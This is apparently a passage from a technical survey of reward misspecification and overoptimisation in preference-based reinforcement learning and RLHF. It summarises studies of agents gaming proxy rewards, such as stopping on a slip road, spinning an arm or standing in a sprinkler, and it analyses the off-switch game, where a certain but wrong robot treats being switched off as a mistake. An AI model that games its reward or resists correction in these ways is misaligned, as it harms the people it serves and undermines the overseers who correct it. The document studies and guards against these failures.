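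Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured what additional comparisons buy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gold-score gain at any n up to 8,192. This best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their theory gives an upper limit of the same shape:

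gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40 per cent. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify optimising further, by about 2.3 nats of divergence.

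Aouad and colleagues chose all the pairs in advance. Their theory also assumes this, so it does not rule out faster progress when a program chooses questions during training, as Asghari and colleagues' program did. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

A gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) chose not to train a language model directly on their gold model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. The curves show how two models' scores diverge, and a person might start objecting before or after that divergence appears.

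Evidence on whether cautious early training protects a model is weaker. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a 14-billion-parameter model exploited its reward ensemble more after more cautious early training, with damage scores of 31, 43 and 146 at three increasing levels of caution. Three scores would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The damage score also depends on dividing by the starting reward, which made the underlying measure swing to minus three million in one run. The finding needs a larger test before anyone acts on it.

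### What the reward leaves out

If no clip shows the door slamming, the reward models cannot learn from the comparisons how to score a slam, and the whole ensemble may agree on a wrong score.

A mistaken reward can do damage suddenly as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated problems: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave a component of the true reward the wrong weight, some replaced a component with a related quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They then trained agents of different capability, mostly by varying the size of their networks. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped abruptly at a particular size.

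In one traffic problem, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward penalised commuting time, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers were stranded indefinitely. This behaviour would have been hard to predict from the smaller agents' results.

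Gao and colleagues found a milder effect. Their six-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as their 1.2-billion-parameter one and exploited the proxy about as much. The traffic agents probably differed because blocking the slip road is a distinct strategy that only the more capable agents discovered, whereas best-of-n selects among answers the model could already write, so its output changes gradually.

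What counts as damage also depends on which reward researchers treat as the true one. In the insulin problem, Pan and colleagues treated a patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the faulty proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar simulator with the roles reversed.

A learned reward can leave something out because the reward model has no input for it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot trained to feed a person. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. When the reward model lacked that input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4 per cent. A robot with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent, so the missing input mattered only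 to the reward model.

The reward may be mistaken if every model in the ensemble scores two clips alike but the teacher consistently prefers one. Engineers can collect such pairs and ask the teacher how the clips differ.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also rank clips correctly for the wrong reason. Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, all labeled without mistakes by a scripted teacher. The table shows how well each model predicted held-out comparisons, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the learned reward and on the true reward, averaged over three seeds.

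| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Good clips in the training data had shown slightly higher joint speeds, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. If the weight is 0.01, a joint speed of 5, typical of the training clips, adds only 0.05 to the reward, which hardly affects any comparison. A speed of 500 adds 5 and outweighs everything else. In the feeding task, the robot's spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon passes behind the person's head, so the reward keeps rising.

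These failures came from the learned reward, not from poor training of the policy. The learned reward gave the spinning arm a return of 45.0 and the arm that reached the target 3.4, so the policy had learned the behavior that scored higher. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task, but it didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself.

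Held-out accuracy predicted policy quality poorly throughout. When the simulated teacher made mistakes, some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent. By EPIC distance, rewards learned from the faulty answers were closer to the true reward on the training clips than those learned from perfect answers, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

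Engineers should therefore compare each input's range during policy training with its range in the teacher's clips. If a joint speed is a hundred times higher during training, and the predicted return is far above that of any clip the teacher liked, that is a strong sign of this fault. Engineers can then find the input responsible by calculating how the predicted reward changes with each input, as Tien and colleagues did.

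### Exploration into danger

Training moves an agent away from familiar behaviour even without an exploration bonus. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, divided a language model's answers by whether they contained words that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. The reward model correctly predicted the gold model's preference for 75.9 per cent of supported answers and 58.1 per cent of unsupported answers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

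A bonus for uncertainty adds to this drift. Suppose the arm has one safe action with a known reward of 0.5 and ten unfamiliar actions with a true reward of 0, which the model scores with errors of standard deviation 0.3. Without a bonus, one of the unfamiliar actions gets the top score 39 per cent of the time. If the ensemble's spread is also 0.3, RUNE's starting weight of 0.05 raises this to 42 per cent, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 73 per cent. If one of the ten actions breaks the handle, the chance of choosing it rises from about 4 per cent without a bonus to about 7 per cent with a weight of 0.5.

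The information gained may justify ordinary mistakes, but a mistake that cannot be undone is harder to justify. If each hard pull has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the handle, the handle has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 pulls. Once it breaks, the arm can earn no more reward at that door. Liang and colleagues trained RUNE in a simulator, which restores the door for every attempt, so their success rates could not reflect such losses.

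On a physical robot, engineers can log the exploration bonus, the contact force and every emergency stop. If the bonus is regularly higher than usual just before a stop, exploration is probably causing the stops. Even in simulation, they can count the states from which the arm cannot return the door to its starting position unaided.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

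J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning it to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets 1 instead of 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always makes the same choice about which rooms to clean. If the robot can choose at random, this proxy can rank two policies the wrong way round. A policy of cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 under both rewards, while a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40 per cent of the time earns 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward.

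Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem, if the set of policies is rich enough to allow small changes in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Each reward defines a direction in the polytope of achievable policies, and unless the two directions match, some small change in policy increases one reward and decreases the other. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

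This definition is very strict, since a single misranked pair of poor policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. A hackable proxy could mislead training, but the definition doesn't measure how likely this is or how much reward would be lost.

Low error on the training data does not limit the loss either. Suppose a gentle opening of the door is worth 1, a brisk one 0.5 and a slam −5. Slams make up 0.5 per cent of the teacher's clips. The reward model is exact for gentle and brisk openings but gives a slam 1.5. Its average error per clip is only 0.005 × 6.5 = 0.03, and it ranks about 99 per cent of random pairs correctly. Yet its best policy is to slam the door every time, with a regret of 6. In general,

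error under new policy ≤ (largest ratio of new to old visit frequency) × error on the data

Door slams are 200 times as frequent under the new policy as in the clips, so the average error is 200 times larger. If the clips contain no slams, the error on the data can be zero, and the ratio of the new policy's error to the error on the data has no limit.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that for linear rewards, the fitted reward converges to the true one in the directions that the comparisons cover. But they also construct a problem with four actions in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The loss persists because comparisons of other actions cannot correct a wrong reward estimate for an action that the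 teacher has hardly judged.

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of a proxy on how people choose one in practice. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, the base policy, and picks a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed is a reasonable proxy under this definition, because human drivers seldom stop permanently on a slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

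In all five test problems, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it still lowered the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (higher is better). The tomato robot's proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants appear watered.

| Problem | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
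| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

They also prove how much a proxy can be trusted away from the base policy. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward,

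true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. If the arm keeps to a third of the base policy's usual behaviour, in the same proportions, χ² is 2. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.43. If the arm concentrates on 4 per cent of the usual behaviour, χ² is 24, and even a proxy gain of 2 does not guarantee any true gain. There is no bound for behaviour the base policy never shows. Engineers cannot calculate r without the true reward, so they have to estimate it from the teacher's judgements.

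### What more comparisons can repair

More comparisons reduce random errors. If the errors in the ten handle scores shrink with the square root of the number of answers, quadrupling the number of answers halves the top score's average overestimate, from 1.54 to 0.77. But the answers have to concern those ten actions, and Aouad and colleagues' results show that the benefit grows slowly when there are too many possible answers to cover.

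Correcting errors caused by gaps in the clips or misleading features requires particular comparisons. Another 50,000 clips of spoons approaching from the front would leave the feeding robot's error in place, but a few clips of spoons behind the head could remove it. The policy trained on the current reward produces such clips, which is another reason to keep asking the teacher about recent behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that feedback can repair a proxy until it is no longer hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Feedback corrects the reward model but does not undo damage the arm has already done, such as breaking a handle.

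Some errors remain no matter how many comparisons the teacher answers. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger reward model, perfect answers and removing irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed. It improved drastically once they gave the reward model an input recording whether a scratch had taken place. More comparisons also can't make up for other missing inputs, such as the sound of a slamming door.

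## Acting cautiously on an uncertain reward

Even after thousands of comparisons, the arm's reward models will predict different rewards for some actions. RUNE adds the size of this difference to the reward, which encourages the arm to try those actions. Subtracting it instead makes the arm avoid them.

### One number, either sign

Suppose the arm knows two ways of opening the door. The table shows the mean and spread (standard deviation) of the models' predictions for each, followed by the score when half the spread is added to or subtracted from the mean.

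| Method | Mean | Spread | Spread added | Spread subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Adding picks B and subtracting picks A.

Adding the uncertainty to the estimated reward is right while the arm can still learn from the result and mistakes do little harm. If A's reward is known and B's is normally distributed, trying B once loses 0.05 on average. If the arm then learns from the teacher's answers how good B is, it can use the better method from then on. This gains an average of 0.175 per attempt over always using A, so one later attempt more than makes up for the loss. If the teacher will answer no more questions, the arm learns nothing from trying B and loses an average of 0.05 each time. The calculation assumes that a bad result spoils only one attempt, which isn't true if B might break the door.

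Subtracting is right when people are about to rely on the policy. In this example the mean alone would also pick A, so caution doesn't change the choice. It can when the uncertain option has the higher mean, and a search over many actions tends to find such options. Suppose B's mean is 0.35, and true rewards across all possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for noisy scores then gives an average true reward of 0.05 for B and 0.28 for A, so B's high score is probably due to luck.

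### Three cautious rules

The simplest cautious rule scores each action by the lowest prediction in the ensemble. Another is the mean minus a weight times the spread. The third is an exponential average, which gives low predictions more influence than high ones:

score = −(1/λ) log [ average of exp(−λ r_i) ]

where r_i is the prediction of model i and λ sets the degree of caution. If the predictions follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, this equals

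mean − λ × variance / 2

The three predictions for pressing the door handle, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, have a mean of 0.40 and a spread of 0.216. The lowest-member rule gives 0.20, and the mean minus half the spread gives 0.29. As λ grows, the exponential average moves from the mean towards the lowest prediction, but the Gaussian formula eventually falls below it.

| λ | Exponential average | Gaussian formula |
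|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.211 | −1.93 |

At λ = 10, the Gaussian formula already gives a score below every model's prediction. A variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling them doubles the spread but quadruples the variance. So a value of λ that worked for one reward ensemble may be far too large for another.

The lowest-member rule works poorly when one model's rewards are consistently lower than another's. Suppose one model gives two clips rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.6 and 0.7. The models disagree about which clip is better, but the lowest prediction always comes from the first, so the second has no influence. Training on comparisons cannot correct a constant shift in a model's rewards. To address this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty to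 the training loss, the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero point.

### Which derivation supports caution

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) connect these rules. They start from the usual objective for language models, the expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. They then derive, in two ways, a single number to use in place of an uncertain reward.

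The Bayesian derivation imagines that an answer with reward r is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and averages this probability over the possible values of r. The result is

β log E[exp(r/β)], or mean + variance/(2β) in the Gaussian case

The adversarial derivation lets an opponent replace the believed distribution of r with a worse one, at a price of β times the KL divergence between them. The result is

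−β log E[exp(−r/β)], or mean − variance/(2β) in the Gaussian case

Only the adversarial derivation penalises uncertainty. The Bayesian one rewards it, so using this kind of Bayesian averaging to justify a cautious rule gets the sign wrong. With β = 0.5, the Bayesian derivation scores A at 0.3025 and B at 0.50, so it still chooses B. The adversarial derivation scores A at 0.2975 and B at 0.00, so it still chooses A.

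The adversarial result is the exponential average with λ = 1/β, which approaches the plain mean as β grows and the lowest member's prediction as β shrinks. The opponent resembles the one in maximum-entropy learning, but it reweights the predictions for a single action instead of moving reward between actions. The mean minus the spread is not one of these limits, but it follows from a variant of the game in which the opponent has a fixed budget of κ nats and no penalty. For a Gaussian reward, the guaranteed value is then the mean minus √(2κ) times the spread, so a weight of 0.5 on the spread corresponds to a budget of 0.125 nats.

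Hahami and colleagues recommend setting the variance penalty from the β already used in training, to avoid tuning a second number, though they concede that β has a different role in each place and the best values may differ. The variance estimate is also rough. Their formula gives a relative error of about 71 per cent for five models and 100 per cent for the three that PEBBLE and RUNE use. The predictions may also not be Gaussian. If eight of ten models score an answer highly and two rate it as bad, the mean mostly reflects the eight high scores, while the lowest-member rule uses only the lowest score, which comes from one of the other two models.

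### What ensembles catch and what they miss

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of cautious ensembles on language models. They used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters in place of a human. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then picked the answer with the highest ensemble score from up to 12,500 candidates.

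The gold score never started to fall when the reward was the lowest score in the ensemble, or the mean minus a variance penalty, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where caution reduced it but removed it only in combination with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

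Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, as those of Coste and colleagues did. Summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time with an average single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the mean of an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with the mean of one pretrained separately. On these tasks, the rule for combining the members' rewards mattered less than how the members differed. Differences between the rules were generally small, though the mean was usually at or near the top and taking the lowest member's reward was generally worse.

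Some errors survived in every ensemble. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons, but about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and lost their numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The ensemble members all gave these changes higher rewards, so there was no disagreement to subtract. This fits a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that, as members are added, an ensemble converges on the policy that is best for the members' average reward. That is the right policy if the members' errors are independent and centred on the truth, but if the members share a bias, the ensemble converges on a policy with that bias.

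The same would happen to a robot arm whose three models all learned to reward touching the handle. A safer signal in that case is whether the behaviour resembles anything the teacher has judged. BSPO, a method by Dai and colleagues, uses a reward model that also predicts which words are likely to come next in its training data. Words that these predictions mark as unsupported receive the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward. With r_min = −1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100. Supported words keep their ordinary values, whereas a KL penalty or a variance penalty also changes the scores of familiar answers.

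In tests with three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under BSPO. Ensembles of four reward models, using either the lowest member's score or a variance penalty, still led to overoptimisation. But BSPO relies on the reward model being right about familiar answers, so it would not help with an error already present in the comparisons.

### Building caution into training

Instead of penalising disagreement, Xu and colleagues retrain a single reward model to be pessimistic. Their method, PET, repeatedly picks the answers that the current model scores highest and adjusts the model to reduce

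(score of the picked answers − score of ordinary answers) + c × prediction loss

The first part lowers the score of whatever a search would find. The second, with weight c, stops the model from lowering scores that the teacher's comparisons support. Summarising policies were then trained by reinforcement learning on the original and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones.

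| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the policy did very badly with the original reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The best results with the two models were almost the same, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without improving on it. Using PET and the penalty together was worse than using either alone, probably because the policy became too cautious. PET did better on a film-review task, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the ordinary method with a KL penalty. All these policies had about one billion parameters. PET's guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true reward, so it doesn't cover cases where the model lacks a necessary input, such as the sound of a slam.

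Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the lowest-member rule to policies. They divide the comparisons among several copies of a language model, train each with a version of DPO, and score an answer by the lowest probability that any copy gives it. Suppose three copies give answer X probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, answer Y 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and answer Z 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average favours X. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so after rescaling, the method chooses Y half the time and the others a quarter each. (The full rule first corrects each copy's probabilities for its own offset.)

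For small, countable problems, PEPO, a cautious version of DPO, provably competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers badly. DPO has no such guarantee. On Llama, PEPO beat the starting model in 76 per cent of comparisons, against 71 and 70 per cent for two other cautious versions of DPO. Adding copies eventually worsened performance on two of the models, since each copy then learns from less data.

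### What caution buys, and when it backfires

Caution may mainly reduce the number of bad outcomes, without changing the average reward. Banerjee and colleagues penalized a policy more for departing from its starting point on answers whose reward was uncertain. Using an ensemble of ten reward models, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 in the ordinary way. The average true reward was statistically the same, 0.34 against 0.31, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 per cent. This risk also fell for six other combinations of policy and reward model, though in one case only from 48 to 41 per cent. Those six results are weaker evidence because the uncertainty was accurate by construction. Each reward came from a range that a language model supplied, and the experimenters defined the true reward as the middle of that range.

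All of these tests used language models. The closest result on robot arms is discouraging, because scores dropped when Nabail and colleagues made a trained arm avoid uncertain plans. But that arm had learned with a bonus for uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of uncertainty about reward.

Caution at one stage of training may also cause problems at the next. In an experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, more conservative offline training, in which DPO held the policy closer to its reference model, was followed by more reward hacking online. They did not subtract disagreement, so the finding is not direct evidence against doing that. They argue that conservative training makes the policy less random, leaving it fewer ways to improve without reward hacking, but their measurements give this little support. The three policies were about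 equally random before online training, and the most conservative one became slightly more random during it. Their proof also shows randomness rising with conservatism, the opposite of what they set out to prove. The result is a reason to check for reward hacking after the switch to online training, but it does not yet justify avoiding conservative training.

### A written reward as evidence

Engineers often write the reward themselves, which gives the agent a single function and no ensemble whose disagreement could indicate uncertainty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how the agent can still be uncertain about the reward. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has places with grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which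 her reward doesn't mention, and drives straight through it.

The robot would do better to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. She presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the world she had in mind, the training world. So the method assumes

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × G)

where G is the true reward that the robot would earn in the training world by following the written one, and b measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

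Suppose Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot along a dirt path or one that sends it over two squares of grass, and she wrote the first. Let b be 1. If each square of grass is truly worth −1, she would choose the dirt-path reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If it is truly worth +1, she would do so with probability 0.12. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. Neither path contains lava, so the robot's belief about lava does not change, and it does not take her choice as evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

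A robot that is uncertain about its reward can still drive into lava unless it plans cautiously. Say each step has a reward of −1, and a route across two squares of lava saves six steps. The robot gives a 10 per cent probability to lava being worth −10 per square and otherwise assumes it is harmless. On average, the lava lowers the total reward by 2 and the shorter route raises it by 6, so a robot that maximises the mean crosses the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including using the worst case for each state, using the worst case for a whole trajectory, and comparing with some baseline behaviour. If one candidate reward gives −10 for lava and another gives −10 for mud, a route with one square of each scores −20 when the robot takes the worst case square by square, but −10 when it has to use one reward for the whole route.

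Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider two sensors that always agree in the training world. In a new place, one sensor registers some squares as the target while the other registers them as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally goes to those squares, because the reward happens to use the first sensor. The cautious robot can't tell which sensor Alice cared about, so it goes to a square where both agree. In the hardest version of the lava test, the robot has no lava detector and avoids lava by reasoning from raw sensor readings.

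The method requires knowing which world the designer had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it, the written reward must also lead to nearly the best behaviour in that world. An engineer who tests a robot arm only on wooden doors should therefore record that fact with the reward, so that a zero weight on glass is not interpreted as permission to hit it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because judging one candidate reward means working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. Worst-case planning can also make a robot refuse anything new, even a harmless carpet, in which case it needs a way to ask about it.

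### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A simulator, or a learned model of how the world responds, can produce a clip of a slamming door, so the teacher can judge the behaviour without anyone slamming a real door. Before the robot arm moves, the program searches through simulated behaviour, shows the teacher the most useful examples and trains the reward model on the teacher's judgements.

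Two searches suit this purpose. The first looks for imagined clips on which the reward models disagree, as disagreement sampling does with recorded clips. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, and can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for a gentle opening and −5 for a slam, but every model predicts 1.5 for the slam. The first search misses the slam because the models agree on it. The second finds it because no other clip has a higher predicted reward. A Bradley–Terry teacher comparing the slam with a gentle opening would reject the slam 99.8 per cent of the time. A few such answers would correct the models without damaging anything. For Alice, a drawing of a route through lava would work equally well.

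The method works only if the clip shows the harm. If a simulator doesn't model breaking glass, the clip will show the arm hitting a pane without damage, and a silent video hides the noise of a slam. If the clips come from a learned world model, the search may also find ones that score highly only because the model is wrong, such as a clip of a door opening before the gripper touches it. Questions about impossible behaviour waste the teacher's time. Engineers can limit the search to short continuations of real recordings, where predictions are more reliable, and use a hand-built simulator for dangers they already know about.

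### A reason to accept correction

People will not foresee every question, so they also need to be able to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) sets out an argument that an agent unsure of its reward has its own reason to allow this. A robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to the person it serves. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the rules, the robot can act and obtain U, switch itself off and obtain 0, or let the person decide. The person knows U. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring is worth

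E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than the better of E[U] and 0. For method B, with a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.50, acting is worth 0.25 and deferring 0.349. The robot gains 0.099 by leaving the switch alone, because the person will block the cases in which B turns out badly.

One objection is that this incentive fades as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the mean stays at 0.25 while the spread shrinks. The last column gives the highest error rate at which the robot still gains by deferring, assuming the person is equally likely to decide wrongly whatever the value of U.

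| Spread | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Largest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.099 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.08% |

For method A (mean 0.30, spread 0.05), the gain is practically zero, and almost any human error would make the robot prefer to act without permission. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version of this. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch, but if the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Learning the reward well, which is the aim of the questioning, therefore weakens the robot's reason to accept correction, though this does no harm if the robot is right.

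The more serious objection is that the robot can be certain and wrong. Suppose every reward it considers possible ignores noise and gives a loud slam a positive value. The robot then calculates that deferring gains nothing. If the person reaches for the switch, it can only treat this as a mistake, since it gives no probability to the slam being bad. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Engineers could reserve some probability for the possibility that none of these rewards is right. With a 1 per cent chance that an unfamiliar action is worth −20, deferring to a reliable person gains 0.2 on average. But the engineers would have to choose both numbers, and the robot's behaviour would then depend more on them than on anything it has learned.

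The argument also applies only to an agent that reasons about what the person knows. An arm trained by PEBBLE on the mean minus the spread cannot choose to defer and has no model of the person at the switch. Subtracting uncertainty from its reward makes it avoid some actions but gives it no reason to accept being stopped. Its emergency stop should cut the power directly, through a circuit the policy cannot operate, and engineers should not reward or penalise the policy for what happens after a stop.

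### When to explore, ask, turn cautious and stop

The table below lists these steps in order for the arm at the door. Each step follows from evidence or calculations above, but nobody has tested the whole schedule.

| Stage | Use of the spread | Questions to the teacher | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | No reward model yet | None | The arm reaches the handle regularly and new episodes look like old ones |
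| Explore and ask | Added, with a shrinking weight | Recent clips, plus imagined clips of dangerous behaviour | Answers stop changing the policy, or about a fifth of the budget remains |
| Turn cautious | Subtracted | Clips from the cautious policy | The policy passes a test by the teacher |
| Use | Subtracted | Clips of anything unfamiliar | Conditions change, which calls for new questions first |

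The first two stages should run in a simulator where possible. On a physical arm, limits on force and speed should apply from the first step, because a bonus for uncertainty can reward irreversible mistakes as well as informative ones. If the arm moves from the simulator to a real door early, it should start acting cautiously then, regardless of how many questions are left.

Because RUNE stores the mean and the spread of the reward models' predictions separately, the program can switch from adding the spread to subtracting it without recalculating either. The network that estimates future return still has to adjust, so it is better to lower the spread's weight from positive to negative over several sessions than to reverse it at once. Before changing the weight, engineers should remove constant shifts and differences in scale between the models. They should also keep the policy close to behaviour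 that the teacher has judged, since subtracting the spread does not correct errors that all the models share.

The last fifth of the budget is for the cautious policy, which will behave differently from the exploring one and may have found new errors in the reward model. Engineers should reserve some of these answers for a test and keep them out of the reward model until the test is over. For example, the teacher could compare 100 pairs of clips from the newest policy and the last accepted one, which takes about seven minutes at four seconds a pair. Engineers can accept the new policy if it wins at least 60 comparisons and otherwise go back to the older one. If the two are equally good, the new one will pass about 3 per cent of the time. The number of tests should be decided in advance, because the chance of at least one such pass in ten tests is about 25 per cent. If the predicted reward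 has risen since the last accepted policy but the teacher does not prefer the new one, the arm is probably exploiting the reward model, and training should stop until new comparisons have corrected it.
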